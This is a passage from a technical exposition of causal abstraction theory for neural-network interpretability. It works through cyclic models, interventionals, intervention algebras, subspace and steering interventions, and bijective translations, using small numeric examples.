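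Bongers and colleagues prove that removal is safe under a condition on the removed group. For every setting of the other variables, the group's own equations must have exactly one solution. One can then substitute that solution into the remaining mechanisms, and the smaller model agrees with the original under every hard intervention on the variables that are left. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can also hold for a group and fail for one of its members, as in an example with four variables:

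- X₁ is a constant
- X₂ is 1 if X₁ = X₃, and X₂ + 1 otherwise
- X₃ copies itself
- X₄ copies X₃

The equation for X₃ allows any value, so X₃ can't be removed on its own. But when X₃ ≠ X₁, the equation for X₂ becomes X₂ = X₂ + 1, which has no solution, so every solution has X₃ = X₁ and X₂ = 1. Given X₁, the pair X₂ and X₃ has exactly one solution, and removing both leaves X₄ = X₁.

This example also shows that the arrows can mislead. No path leads from X₁ to X₄, since X₁ is a parent only of X₂, and X₂ is a parent only of itself. Yet changing X₁ from 2 to 7 changes X₄ from 2 to 7. In an acyclic model, an intervention affects only variables downstream of it, and researchers who trace circuits in feed-forward networks rely on this. In a cyclic model, an equation can also affect its own parents by ruling out some of their values.

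Simple models, as Bongers and colleagues define them, avoid all these problems. A model is simple if, for every group of its variables, the group's equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the other variables. Every acyclic model is simple, and so is the cyclic model with x = ½y + 3 and y = ½x. The model with u, v and w is not, because the equations for u and w have no solution when v is 1. A simple model stays simple after any hard intervention and after the removal of any variables, and its arrows have their usual meaning. Checking a group in a linear model means checking whether a matrix is invertible. For a non-linear network with many units, it would be necessary to check an enormous number of groups, unless some general property of the weights determined whether the network is simple.

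### Solutions that no process reaches

A system may never enter a state that is the unique solution of its equations. The equation x = −2x + 3 has one solution, x = 1. If each new x is computed as −2 times the old one, plus 3, then starting from 1.1 gives 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The distance from 1 doubles at every step, so the process reaches 1 only if it starts there. Read only as a constraint on x, the equation does not specify whether its solution attracts or repels.

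Madaleno and colleagues write a linear model as X = BX + ε, where B is the matrix of weights and ε is the noise. The model has exactly one solution if I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix. The process settles only if all eigenvalues of B have absolute value below 1. In the example above, B is the single number −2. The model has exactly one solution because I − B = 3, which is invertible, but the process does not settle because the absolute value of B is 2.

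Their five-variable example shows that models with the same solutions can differ in this respect. Without noise and with X₁ = 1, the original model has X₂ = 1.2X₁ − 0.3X₄, X₃ = 2X₂, X₄ = −X₃ and X₅ = 3X₂, and its solution is X₂ = 3, X₃ = 6, X₄ = −6 and X₅ = 9. A second model reverses the loop, with X₂ = ½X₃, X₃ = −X₄ and X₄ = 4X₁ − (10/3)X₂, and has the same solution. Each pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance by 0.6 in the original and by 5/3 in the reversed model, so the original settles and the reversed one diverges. The models also respond differently to interventions. Fixing X₃ at 0 gives X₅ = 3.6 in the original and X₅ = 0 in the reversed model.

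With suitable noise, the two models produce the same observations, so we cannot distinguish them by passive observation. Earlier work chose between such candidates by keeping one whose loop settles. Madaleno and colleagues do not assume that the loop settles. They prove that all the candidates share the same most detailed acyclic summary, provided that the noise terms are independent and at most one is normally distributed. In a trained network, the weights are known, so we know the direction of a loop, but we still need to check whether it settles.

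The order of updates can matter too. If the latch starts at X = 6 with Y false, which is not a solution, updating X first leads to (0, false), and updating Y first leads to (6, true). Updating both at once at every step makes the latch alternate between (0, true) and (6, false) forever.

The unrolled model is the safer description of a recurrent network because it also covers networks that oscillate or diverge. If the input changes at every step, as it does when a network processes text, the network may have no equilibrium for the folded model to describe.

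Deep equilibrium networks are a different case, because the equation is part of their definition. The output of such a network is a state that one layer maps to itself, and a numerical solver searches for that state. A solver can find solutions that repeatedly applying the layer would not. Newton's method, for example, solves x = −2x + 3 in one step from any starting point. A cyclic causal model therefore suits these networks well as long as the equation has exactly one solution, both for the input and after each intervention. If it has several, the output also depends on the solver and its starting point, which are not in the equation. One remedy is to make the solver's steps variables of the model, which unrolls the model again.

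Experiments that copy activations between runs have the same requirement. Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention as setting variables to the values they take on another input, so that input must have a single solution. Neither of their cyclic examples is a neural network, so the paper does not test this.

Whether x = −2x + 3 counts as a loop depends on which operations are allowed. Bongers and colleagues treat it as equivalent to x = 1, since the two equations have the same solution and no hard intervention can tell them apart. By their definition x is then not its own parent, although by the definition of Geiger and colleagues it is. An operation that adds 1 to the old mechanism's output does tell the equations apart. It turns x = 1 into x = 2, and it turns x = −2x + 3 into x = −2x + 4, whose solution is 4/3. So if interventions can depend on the old mechanism, two models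 with the same solutions under every hard intervention may not be interchangeable.

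## Interventionals and the ones that behave like setting a variable

An interventional is a rule that takes old mechanisms and returns new ones. Suppose the shop with the apples adds a packaging charge of 1 euro, so that the new mechanism for the price is the old one plus 1. The tariff P = 3(A + B) becomes P = 3(A + B) + 1, and in a shop that charges 4 euros per kilogram, the new tariff is P = 4(A + B) + 1. No single soft intervention can do this in both shops, because a soft intervention installs the same new mechanism regardless of the old one.

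Geiger and colleagues define an interventional on a finite set of variables as a family of functions, one for each variable in the set. Each function takes the old mechanisms of all the variables in the set and returns a new mechanism for its own variable. A neuron's new mechanism can therefore depend on a neighbouring neuron's old mechanism. Variables outside the set keep their mechanisms.

Hard and soft interventions are special cases of interventionals. A soft intervention ignores the old mechanism and always returns the same new one. A hard intervention is a soft intervention whose new mechanism is a constant.

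| Rule for the price | Shop with P = 3(A + B) | Shop with P = 4(A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: return the constant 5 | P = 5 | P = 5 |
| Soft: return 2(A + B) + 1 | P = 2(A + B) + 1 | P = 2(A + B) + 1 |
| Interventional: return the old mechanism plus 1 | P = 3(A + B) + 1 | P = 4(A + B) + 1 |

### Fixing part of a vector

The two neurons that hold c + d and c − d need a rule of this kind. The aim was to set c to 5 on every input while the network goes on computing d, and no hard intervention could do it. Half the difference between the neurons is d, so the new mechanisms are

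$$N_1 = 5 + \tfrac12(F_1 - F_2), \qquad N_2 = 5 - \tfrac12(F_1 - F_2)$$

where F₁ and F₂ are the old ones. When c = 3 and d = 1, the neurons would have held 4 and 2, and now they hold 6 and 4. When c = 3 and d = 7, they would have held 10 and −4, and now they hold 12 and −2, so d is still 7.

The same idea works for any part of a hidden vector that lies in a subspace. Let F be the joint mechanism of the n neurons in the vector, and let h = F(v) be the vector it returns for the total setting v. Choose k directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, and write them as the rows of a matrix R with k rows and n columns. Such rows are orthonormal, which means that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The product Rh lists the coordinates of h along the k directions, and RᵀRh is the part of h that lies in their subspace. So h splits into two parts:

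$$h = R^\top R h + (h - R^\top R h)$$

To set the coordinates to chosen values r, replace the first part with Rᵀr and keep the second. The new mechanism is

$$v \mapsto F(v) + R^\top\big(r - R\,F(v)\big)$$

Multiplying the new vector by R gives RF(v) + RRᵀ(r − RF(v)), which equals r because RRᵀ is the identity. The added term is a combination of the rows of R, so it doesn't change the component of F(v) orthogonal to them.

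For the two neurons, R has the single row (1, 1)/√2. The coordinate of (4, 2) along it is 6/√2 = 3√2, and in general the coordinate is c√2. Setting c to 5 therefore means setting r to 5√2. The formula adds 2√2/√2 = 2 to each neuron and gives (6, 4), as before.

The rows must have length 1. With the row (1, 1), the coordinate of (4, 2) is 6, and the target for c = 5 is 10. The formula then adds 4 to each neuron, which gives (8, 6) and c = 7 instead of 5.

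Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the formula on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers. They define R with the directions as columns, but their formula works only if the directions are rows. Their hidden vector covers six token positions with 768 numbers each, 4,608 in all, and their largest subspace has 256 dimensions. The network still computes the other 4,352 dimensions as before. They set r to the coordinates the network produces on a different input.

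Choosing r = 0 removes the vector's component in the subspace. Researchers use this for concept erasure, where they delete the directions they think carry a concept and check which abilities the network loses.

For any single network, a soft intervention can copy the effect of the formula. Suppose c is an input x₁ and d is another input x₂. The soft intervention N₁ = 5 + x₂, N₂ = 5 − x₂ then does the same as the interventional. But if another network with the same variables computes d as 3x₂, this soft intervention changes d to x₂. The interventional leaves d at 3x₂, because it is defined in terms of the network's existing mechanisms.

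The difference matters even to someone who studies a single network, because every intervention turns the network into a new model. Suppose an experimenter has already set d to 7. On the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the neurons then hold 10 and −4. Setting c to 5 with the interventional changes them to 12 and −2, and d stays at 7. Setting c to 5 with the soft copy changes them to 6 and 4, and d returns to 1, which undoes the earlier intervention.

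An interventional on neurons from different layers can also create a cycle. If F₂ takes N₁ as input, the new mechanism of N₁ depends on N₁ itself.

### Cutting arrows, steering and editing weights

Other common experiments on networks also reuse the old mechanism. Edge ablation cuts a single arrow between two variables. The receiving variable's new mechanism is the old one with a fixed value in place of the input from that arrow. If we cut the arrow from B to P and use the value 0, the price becomes F(A, 0) = 3A, while B keeps its value.

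In the transformer with two layers and three positions, the vector R¹₁ has five outgoing arrows, to A²₁, A²₂, A²₃, M²₁ and R²₁. Fixing R¹₁ changes what all five receive, whereas ablating the edge from R¹₁ to A²₃ can change only what A²₃ receives. Researchers use edge ablation to test a proposed circuit by cutting every connection outside it and checking whether the behaviour they want to explain remains.

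Activation steering adds a fixed vector s to a hidden vector, so the new mechanism is F(v) + s. If the network uses the direction of s for some property of the text, such as its sentiment, adding s can change that property in the model's output without further training.

A vector can steer a network that does not normally use it. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on every input but has a large outgoing weight. Adding 10 to the neuron's value changes the network's output, but copying its value from one input to another never does, because the value is always 0. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis based only on steering may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons.

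Editing a weight in one network is a soft intervention, but the general instruction "set this weight to 0.5 and keep the others" is an interventional, since the other weights come from the old mechanism. If a variable is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the new mechanism is the old one with the relevant input set to 0, plus 0.5 times that input. In the shop, raising the price of the second bag to 5 euros per kilogram gives F(A, 0) + 5B = 3A + 5B. For a neuron with a non-linear function, the rule applies to the sum that enters the function. Setting a weight to 0 is the same as cutting the arrow and using 0 in place of the input.

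### Earlier versions of the idea

Interventions that modify a mechanism without replacing it are older than mechanistic interpretability. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) distinguishes structural from parametric interventions. A structural intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when a coin flip decides which patients receive a drug. A parametric intervention keeps the variable's causes but changes how it responds to them. One example raises people's incomes by $10,000 a year, so that income still depends on education and family background. Another inverts the probabilities of a yes-or-no variable. Both examples build the new mechanism from the old one, though the paper's definition does not require this.

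Parametric interventions, which keep the arrows into a variable, are useful for discovering an unknown causal graph. If experimenters can intervene on several variables at once and there are no hidden common causes, one experiment with parametric interventions is enough to find the graph. Structural interventions need up to log₂N + 1 experiments for N variables, or four for eight variables. However, the single parametric experiment requires more statistical tests and larger samples.

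*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theory of abstraction to soft interventions. Part of the motivation was neural networks, where raising a weight changes a mechanism without fixing any activation. In one of the paper's examples, a low-level model adds two bits and stores the result in two bits, a carry and a low bit. The high-level model stores the sum as one number, Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂. Fixing the low bit at 1 is a hard intervention on the low-level model, but at the high level it becomes the soft intervention Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1.

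| Y₁ | Y₂ | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The term 2Y₁Y₂ is the carry, which the intervention leaves unchanged, so the soft intervention has to contain a copy of it. An interventional can have the same effect with the rule "take the old result and set its last binary digit to 1", which needs no copy of the carry and applies to any mechanism for Y₃.

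Soft interventions also weaken the classical guarantee that the map τ on states determines the map ω on interventions. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, the low-level variables are integers, and each high-level variable is true when its corresponding integer is even. A soft intervention makes X₃ the sum of X₁ and X₂, which is even when both are even or both are odd. In this model X₁ and X₂ are never both odd, so the high-level rules "Y₃ is true if Y₁ = Y₂" and "Y₃ is true if Y₁ and Y₂ are both true" always give the same result, and either could be the translation of the soft intervention.

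They restore the guarantee by requiring the mechanisms of the two models to agree on every setting, including those the models never reach. When both numbers are odd, only the rule Y₁ = Y₂ gives the right answer. In Geiger and colleagues' later theory, the researcher instead has to specify ω along with τ.

### Every map from models to models

The generality of interventionals has a drawback. A model on a given set of variables is just a list of mechanisms, and an interventional on all the variables takes the whole list and returns a new one. So the interventionals on all the variables include every function from models to models with the same variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this as the definition.

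There are far more interventionals than hard or soft interventions. A single yes-or-no variable has four possible mechanisms (always yes, always no, copy itself and negate itself), so there are four models. If we count doing nothing as an intervention, there are 3 hard interventions, 5 soft ones and 4⁴ = 256 interventionals. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 9 hard interventions, 289 soft ones and 256²⁵⁶ interventionals, a number with 617 digits.

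Most of these rules do not correspond to changing any recognizable part of a model. For example, a rule could swap the mechanisms of two variables, or double a price only if the old tariff charged for the second bag. The order of even sensible rules can matter. Adding a charge of 1 euro and then doubling the price gives 6(A + B) + 2, but doubling first and then adding the charge gives 6(A + B) + 1. Applying the charge twice adds 2 euros, whereas fixing the price at 5 twice is the same as fixing it once. So the classical guarantee about order and overwriting does not hold for interventionals in general.

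Geiger and colleagues respond by requiring, in their definition of an exact transformation, that the allowed interventionals on each model form an intervention algebra.

### Two rules that restore order

An intervention algebra is a set of interventionals that combine with one another exactly as hard interventions do. More precisely, the interventionals must correspond one-to-one with the hard interventions on some list of variables, which may differ from the model's own. Performing two interventionals in sequence must correspond to performing their matching hard interventions in the same order.

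The definition uses two properties of hard interventions. Interventions on different variables commute, and when two interventions set the same variable, the later one overwrites the earlier one. Geiger and colleagues call the second property left-annihilativity because they write the earlier intervention on the left.

Both are claims about every model. Two orders must produce the same mechanisms whatever mechanisms they start from, and giving the same solution in one particular network is not enough.

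With these two rules, one can reduce any sequence of settings to a standard form. First drop every setting that a later one overwrites, and then sort the rest in some fixed order of the variables. For example, take the sequence

A = 4, P = 5, B = 2, A = 1, B = 3.

The later settings of A and B overwrite A = 4 and B = 2, which leaves P = 5, A = 1, B = 3. Sorting these alphabetically by variable gives A = 1, B = 3, P = 5.

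Two sequences have the same normal form exactly when the rules can turn one into the other. Both steps of reducing a sequence to normal form use only the two rules, so the rules can turn any sequence into any other with the same normal form. To drop A = 4, for instance, we can use commutativity to move it right past P = 5 and B = 2 until it is next to A = 1, which overwrites it. Sorting only swaps neighbours with different targets, which commutativity also allows. Conversely, neither rule changes a sequence's normal form, so sequences that the rules can turn into each other have the same one.

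Geiger and colleagues use this to prove that the two rules produce an intervention algebra from any collection of labels divided into groups (their Theorem 20). The rules are that labels in different groups commute and labels in the same group overwrite one another. The algebra's elements are finite sequences of labels, and two sequences count as equal if the rules can turn one into the other.

The proof turns each group into a variable whose possible values are the labels in that group. A sequence of labels becomes a sequence of hard interventions, and sequences with the same normal form give the same overall hard intervention. If two normal forms differ, one sets some variable to a value that the other does not give it, so their hard interventions differ too. Every hard intervention on finitely many variables comes from some sequence, and joining two sequences corresponds to carrying out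 one intervention after the other, which completes the required match.

Theorem 21 applies the same argument to any set of soft interventions that each target a single variable, together with all their combinations. These obey the same two rules, so they form an intervention algebra. The new variables have mechanisms as their values. In the shop, the new variable for the price would be "the tariff", with values such as 3(A + B), 2(A + B) + 1 and the constant 5, so choosing a tariff sets this variable. The theorem covers only how interventions combine, so the resulting model may still contain cycles and have no solution.

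A set of interventionals can obey both rules and still fail to be an intervention algebra. Suppose a price tag shows either a number or "sold out". One group of operations sets the last digit of the price and leaves a "sold out" tag unchanged. A second group has one operation, which replaces the price with "sold out". Operations from different groups commute, since both orders end in "sold out", and within each group the later operation overwrites the earlier one. But "set the digit to 2, then mark as sold out" has the same effect as "set the digit to 7, then mark as sold out". This never happens with hard interventions on two different variables, because setting the second variable does not erase the first. Theorem 20 avoids the problem by treating sequences as equal only when the rules make them equal. Applying it to real operations also requires checking that different normal forms have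 different effects.

The classical order on interventions carries over to intervention algebras. Geiger and colleagues define one intervention as lying below another if performing it after the other changes nothing. For example, fixing A at 4 has no effect after an intervention that sets A to 4 and B to 1, so it lies below that intervention. Because the definition uses only composition, it also applies to interventionals that fix no original variable. The map ω must preserve this order.

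Assignments in a computer program follow the same rules. The lines x := 4, y := 2, x := 1 leave the same values in memory as y := 2, x := 1. Geiger and colleagues remark that every intervention algebra has this form. This is true as long as each program variable can have its own range of values. A line such as x := x + 1 does not fit, because running it twice has a different effect from running it once.

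### Which operations pass

Geiger and colleagues use decimal digits as an example of a set of interventionals that behave like setting variables. Setting a number's tens digit to 9 means subtracting ten times the old tens digit and adding 90, which turns 472 into 492. Setting the tens digit to 3 afterwards gives 432, the same as setting it to 3 directly. The tens and ones digits can be set in either order. The new variables are the digits, each with a value from 0 to 9. A digit is not a direction in a vector space, so intervention algebras are not limited to linear subspaces.

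The next table tests the overwriting rule on four operations. The last two columns must agree.

| Operations | Start | After the first | After both | After the second alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tens digit to 9, then to 3 | 472 | 492 | 432 | 432 |
| Set c to 5, then to 8 | (4, 2) | (6, 4) | (9, 7) | (9, 7) |
| Negate, then negate again | true | false | true | false |
| Add (2, 2), then add (2, 2) again | (4, 2) | (6, 4) | (8, 6) | (6, 4) |

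Negating a mechanism doesn't behave like setting a variable, although negating it once can look like a soft intervention. If Y is true when X > 5, negating Y's mechanism gives the same model as replacing it with X ≤ 5. Repeating the replacement changes nothing, but negating again restores the original mechanism.

Steering does not behave like setting a variable, because adding a vector twice gives double the shift. Doing a hard intervention twice has the same effect as doing it once, so every member of an intervention algebra must have this property, and relabelling the variables cannot make steering satisfy it. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless suggest representing steering in their framework by defining ω on steering interventions. Taken literally, this conflicts with their requirement that these interventions belong to an intervention algebra.

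There are two ways to avoid the conflict. One is to set the coordinate along the steering direction to a chosen value, as the subspace formula does. This operation passes the test in the second row of the table. The other is to add a variable S to the model, with the constant mechanism 0, and let the hidden vector be F(v) + S. Steering is then a hard intervention on S, and a second setting of S overwrites the first. Eberhardt and Scheines similarly represent their interventions as an extra variable that is on or off. The $10,000 rise in income is a shift, like steering, but switching it on twice raises income only once.

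Setting a weight behaves like setting a variable. In the shop, setting the price of the second bag to 5 and then to 7 euros per kilogram gives 3A + 7B, the same as setting it directly to 7, and the order in which we set the two bags' prices doesn't matter. Adding to a weight or doubling it doesn't behave this way, for the same reason that steering doesn't.

Edge ablation behaves like setting a variable only if each arrow has a single replacement value. Cutting the arrow from B to P with the value 0 gives P = 3A. Cutting it again with the value 2 changes nothing, because P no longer depends on B. The second cut alone would have given P = 3A + 6. The first ablation therefore determines the result, whereas setting a variable twice keeps the second value. With one fixed value for each arrow, this conflict cannot arise, and cuts of different arrows commute.

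Many practical changes to language models fail the commutativity test. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined three kinds of change: editing facts, compressing the model and making it unlearn dangerous knowledge. They tried 417 combinations, mainly on the open model Llama-3 8B, and found that the order often mattered a great deal. When they edited facts by further training and then pruned the model, which means setting some of its weights to zero, the edits disappeared much faster than when they pruned first. For quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, it was better to edit first with the GPTQ method but to compress first with AWQ.

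Rounding a single weight shows how the order of editing and compression can matter. Suppose a weight is 0.4, an edit adds 0.2, and compression rounds to the nearest whole number. Editing first gives 0.6, which rounds to 1. Rounding first gives 0, the edit makes it 0.2, and compressing again gives 0. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also compressed again after an edit. The commutativity rule does not apply here because it concerns different targets, and both operations act on the same weight. Kolbeinsson and colleagues' measure of order sensitivity is weaker than the rule because it compares the test scores of the two resulting models. Different scores prove that the order matters, but two different models could have equal scores.

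Subspaces can fail in the same way if their directions are not at right angles. For example, we can apply two operations from the subspace formula, starting from the vector (0, 0). One sets the component along (1, 0) to 1, and the other sets the component along (1, 1)/√2 to 0.

- If we set the component along (1, 0) first, the vector becomes (1, 0). Its component along (1, 1)/√2 is then 1/√2, and removing it gives (0.5, −0.5).
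- If we start with (1, 1)/√2, its component is already 0, so nothing changes. Setting the component along (1, 0) then gives (1, 0).

Each operation moves the vector along its own direction. If the two directions are not perpendicular, this also changes the component along the other direction. In the first order, the second step moves the vector by −1/√2 along (1, 1)/√2, which lowers the component along (1, 0) from 1 to 0.5. The operations commute for every starting vector and every choice of values only if the directions are perpendicular. The directions for c and d, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are perpendicular, so we can set c and d in either order.

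Neither order gives a vector that meets both conditions. The vector (0.5, −0.5) has the wrong component along (1, 0), and (1, 0) has the wrong component along (1, 1)/√2. The only vector that meets both is (1, −1). To reach it, we can call the two neurons x and y and describe the vector by x and x + y. Setting x to 1 while holding x + y at 0 moves the vector from (0, 0) to (1, −1), and setting x + y to 0 while holding x fixed then changes nothing. The two operations now commute, even though the directions are not perpendicular. The effect of an operation on one quantity therefore depends on which other quantities stay fixed, which means it depends on a complete choice of new variables for the model's state.

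## Bijective translation of a model's state

Choosing a complete set of new variables for a model defines a map τ from its old total settings to new ones. If τ sends different settings to different settings and reaches every new total setting, it is a bijection, and its inverse τ⁻¹ recovers the old state exactly. Geiger et al. call the model rewritten in the new variables a bijective translation of the old one. Sutter et al. and *Parasite Features* (2026) call a bijection that exposes variables hidden in a network's activations an alignment map.

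### Exact transformation for interventionals

Bijective translation is a special case of exact transformation, which Geiger and colleagues first define for interventionals in general. Take two causal models, M and M*, possibly with different variables. Choose an intervention algebra Ψ of interventionals on M and another, Ψ*, on M*. As in the classical definition, τ translates settings and ω preserves the order on interventions, but ω now takes members of Ψ to members of Ψ*. Each map may leave some of its inputs without a value, but it must reach everything on the other side. M* is an exact transformation of M under τ and ω if, for every interventional I that ω translates,

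$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

For cyclic models, both sides of the condition are sets of solutions and must be equal. If τ is undefined for a solution on the left, Geiger and colleagues map that solution to an extra symbol. The symbol is not a total setting of M*, so the sets differ and the condition fails.

Lorenz and Tull suggest a stronger requirement on ω, that translating "do I, then J" should give the translation of I followed by the translation of J. This implies that ω preserves order, because if J lies below I, then doing J after I changes nothing, so doing ω(J) after ω(I) changes nothing either. Bijective translations meet the stronger requirement too.

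### New mechanisms from old ones

Let F be the function that applies all of a model's mechanisms at once, taking a total setting and returning a new value for every variable. A solution is a setting v with F(v) = v. The mechanisms of the bijective translation are

$$F^* = \tau \circ F \circ \tau^{-1}$$

The mechanism for each new variable translates a setting of the new variables back into the old ones, applies the old mechanisms, translates the result forward, and returns that variable's value.

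We can try this on the two neurons that hold c + d and c − d. Suppose the network has inputs x₁ and x₂, neurons N₁ = x₁ + x₂ and N₂ = x₁ − x₂, and output O = N₁ + N₂. Let τ keep the inputs and the output, and replace the neurons with C = ½(N₁ + N₂) and D = ½(N₁ − N₂). Translating back gives N₁ = C + D and N₂ = C − D. The old mechanisms then return x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ for the neurons and (C + D) + (C − D) = 2C for the output. Translating forward gives

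- C = x₁
- D = x₂
- O = 2C

In the old variables, both neurons depend on both inputs, and the output depends on both neurons. In the new variables, only x₁ affects C, and the output O depends only on C, not on D. So the graph goes from six arrows to three, although both models describe the same computation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares a bijective translation to a relabelling and notes that it is neither stronger nor weaker than an abstraction. A constructive abstraction may discard detail but must build each new variable from its own separate group of old ones, whereas a bijective translation keeps all the detail and may mix the old variables freely. "Relabelling" understates the change, because the choice of variables affects both the causal arrows and what it means to change one variable while leaving the others alone.

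### The interventional behind each hard intervention

Fixing a new variable must correspond to some operation on the old model, and Geiger and colleagues construct it explicitly. Suppose a hard intervention i* fixes some of the new variables. Let H be the map that takes a total setting of the new variables, overwrites the entries that i* fixes, and leaves the rest alone. The matching interventional on the old model is

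$$F \;\mapsto\; \tau^{-1} \circ H \circ \tau \circ F$$

The new mechanisms run the old ones, translate the result, overwrite the chosen entries and translate back.

For the two neurons, fixing C at 5 in this way yields the earlier interventional that sets c while the network still computes d.

These interventionals combine as hard interventions do. If we perform one with overwriting map H₁ and then another with H₂, the mechanisms become

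$$\tau^{-1} \circ H_2 \circ \tau \circ \tau^{-1} \circ H_1 \circ \tau \circ F = \tau^{-1} \circ H_2 \circ H_1 \circ \tau \circ F$$

because τ and τ⁻¹ cancel in the middle. Only the order of the two overwritings matters, as it does for the hard interventions themselves, so the interventionals form an intervention algebra. The map ω sends each one to its hard intervention. This restores a classical guarantee that soft interventions weakened, since choosing τ again settles ω.

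### Why the solutions match

Theorem 30 in Geiger and colleagues' paper states that a bijective translation is an exact transformation under this τ and ω. The proof shows that each set of solutions contains the other. Here I⟨F⟩ denotes the old model's mechanisms after the interventional, and G* = H ∘ F* denotes the new model's mechanisms after the hard intervention.

Start with any solution v of the old model after the interventional, and translate it:

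| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| τ(v) = τ(I⟨F⟩(v)) | v is a solution, so I⟨F⟩(v) = v |
| = τ(τ⁻¹(H(τ(F(v))))) | definition of the interventional |
| = H(τ(F(v))) | τ undoes τ⁻¹ |
| = H(F\*(τ(v))) | F\*(τ(v)) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(τ(v)))) = τ(F(v)) |
| = G\*(τ(v)) | definition of G\* |

The first and last lines together give τ(v) = G*(τ(v)), so τ(v) is a solution of the new model after the hard intervention.

For the other direction, start with any solution v* of the new model after the hard intervention, and translate it back:

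| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| τ⁻¹(v\*) = τ⁻¹(G\*(v\*)) | v\* is a solution, so G\*(v\*) = v\* |
| = τ⁻¹(H(F\*(v\*))) | definition of G\* |
| = τ⁻¹(H(τ(F(τ⁻¹(v\*))))) | definition of F\* |
| = I⟨F⟩(τ⁻¹(v\*)) | definition of the interventional |

So τ⁻¹(v*) is a solution of the old model after the interventional, and τ maps it to v*. Every solution of either model has a counterpart in the other. Since τ is one-to-one, the two models have equally many solutions, whereas an exact transformation in general can merge several low-level solutions into one.

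The proof uses nothing about the variables except that τ has an inverse. The result therefore also holds for cyclic models, non-numeric variables, and maps τ that are nonlinear or even discontinuous.

### A 20-degree rotation

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small network that computes "and". The inputs X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1. The hidden neurons Y₁ and Y₂ hold the pair of inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the output Z undoes the rotation and checks that the inputs add up to 2. With the coefficients rounded to two decimals, the mechanisms are

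- Y₁ = 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂
- Y₂ = −0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂
- Z = 1 if 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂ equals 2, and 0 otherwise

Neither hidden neuron holds an input. The translation τ rotates the hidden pair (Y₁, Y₂) back, giving U₁ = 0.94Y₁ − 0.34Y₂ and U₂ = 0.34Y₁ + 0.94Y₂, and leaves the other variables unchanged.

| Inputs | (Y₁, Y₂) | (U₁, U₂) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, −0.34) | (1, 0) | 0 |
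| (0, 1) | (0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.28, 0.60) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The new mechanisms are U₁ = X₁, U₂ = X₂, and Z = 1 if U₁ + U₂ equals 2.

When the network runs on (1, 1) and U₁ is fixed at 0, the translated pair changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Rotating it forward again moves the hidden neurons from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94), and the output flips from 1 to 0. The intervention subtracts (0.94, −0.34) from the hidden vector, which leaves the network in the same state as the input (0, 1) does.

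Setting a single neuron fails here as it did for c and d. If we run the network on (0, 1) and copy Y₁ from the run on (1, 1), the translated variables are 0.88 and 1.32, and the output stays at 0. Fixing U₁ at 1 instead gives the correct output, 1.

### Translations that mix layers

The rotation acts only on the two hidden neurons, neither of which is a parent of the other. The theorem also covers translations that mix a variable with its parent, and these can leave the model without a unique solution.

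Take the acyclic model X = 1, Y = −2X, whose only solution is (1, −2). Let the new variables be U = X + Y and W = X − Y. This is a bijection, with X = ½(U + W) and Y = ½(U − W). The old mechanisms return 1 for X and −2X = −(U + W) for Y, so the new mechanisms are

$$U = 1 - (U + W), \qquad W = 1 + (U + W)$$

Each variable now depends on itself and the other, so the model is cyclic. Without interventions, it still has exactly one solution. Adding the equations gives U + W = 2, so U = −1 and W = 3, the translation of (1, −2).

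| Hard intervention | Solutions (U, W) | Matching mechanisms for X and Y | Solutions (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 3) | X = 1, Y = −2X | (1, −2) |
| W = 5 | (−2, 5) | X = 3 − X, Y = −2 − X | (1.5, −3.5) |
| U = 0 | none | X = X + ½, Y = −X − ½ | none |
| U = −1 | (−1, w) for any w | X = X, Y = −X − 1 | (x, −x − 1) for any x |

Fixing U at 0 leaves the equation W = 1 + W, which has no solution. Fixing U at −1, the value it already had, leaves W = W, which any number satisfies. The theorem holds in every row, because the two sets of solutions translate into each other. But the translated model does not always have exactly one solution after a hard intervention, as the original model did.

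A translation that mixes layers can change the effect of an intervention even if it creates no cycle. With U = X and W = X + Y, the new mechanisms are U = 1 and W = 1 − 2U, which form an acyclic model with the solution U = 1, W = −1. Fixing U at 3 gives W = −5, which means Y = −8. But fixing X at 3 in the original model gives Y = −6 and X + Y = −3.

The discrepancy arises because F applies all the old mechanisms at once. The new mechanism of W adds the output of X's old mechanism, which is 1, to the output of Y's, which is −6 when X is 3. A hard intervention on X would have deleted the mechanism that returns 1, but W's new mechanism still uses its output. The theorem still holds here because the interventional that matches "U = 3" sets X to 3 and also changes the mechanism of Y to −2 − 2X, whereas the hard intervention only fixes X at 3.

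Translations that stay within a layer avoid both problems. We can divide the variables of an acyclic model into layers, with arrows running only from earlier layers to later ones, and give each layer its own bijection. The new mechanisms for a layer use τ⁻¹ to recover the old values of earlier layers, compute the layer's old values with the old mechanisms, and apply the layer's bijection. Each new variable therefore depends only on earlier layers, so the translated model is acyclic. If it has finitely many variables, it has exactly one solution after any hard intervention.

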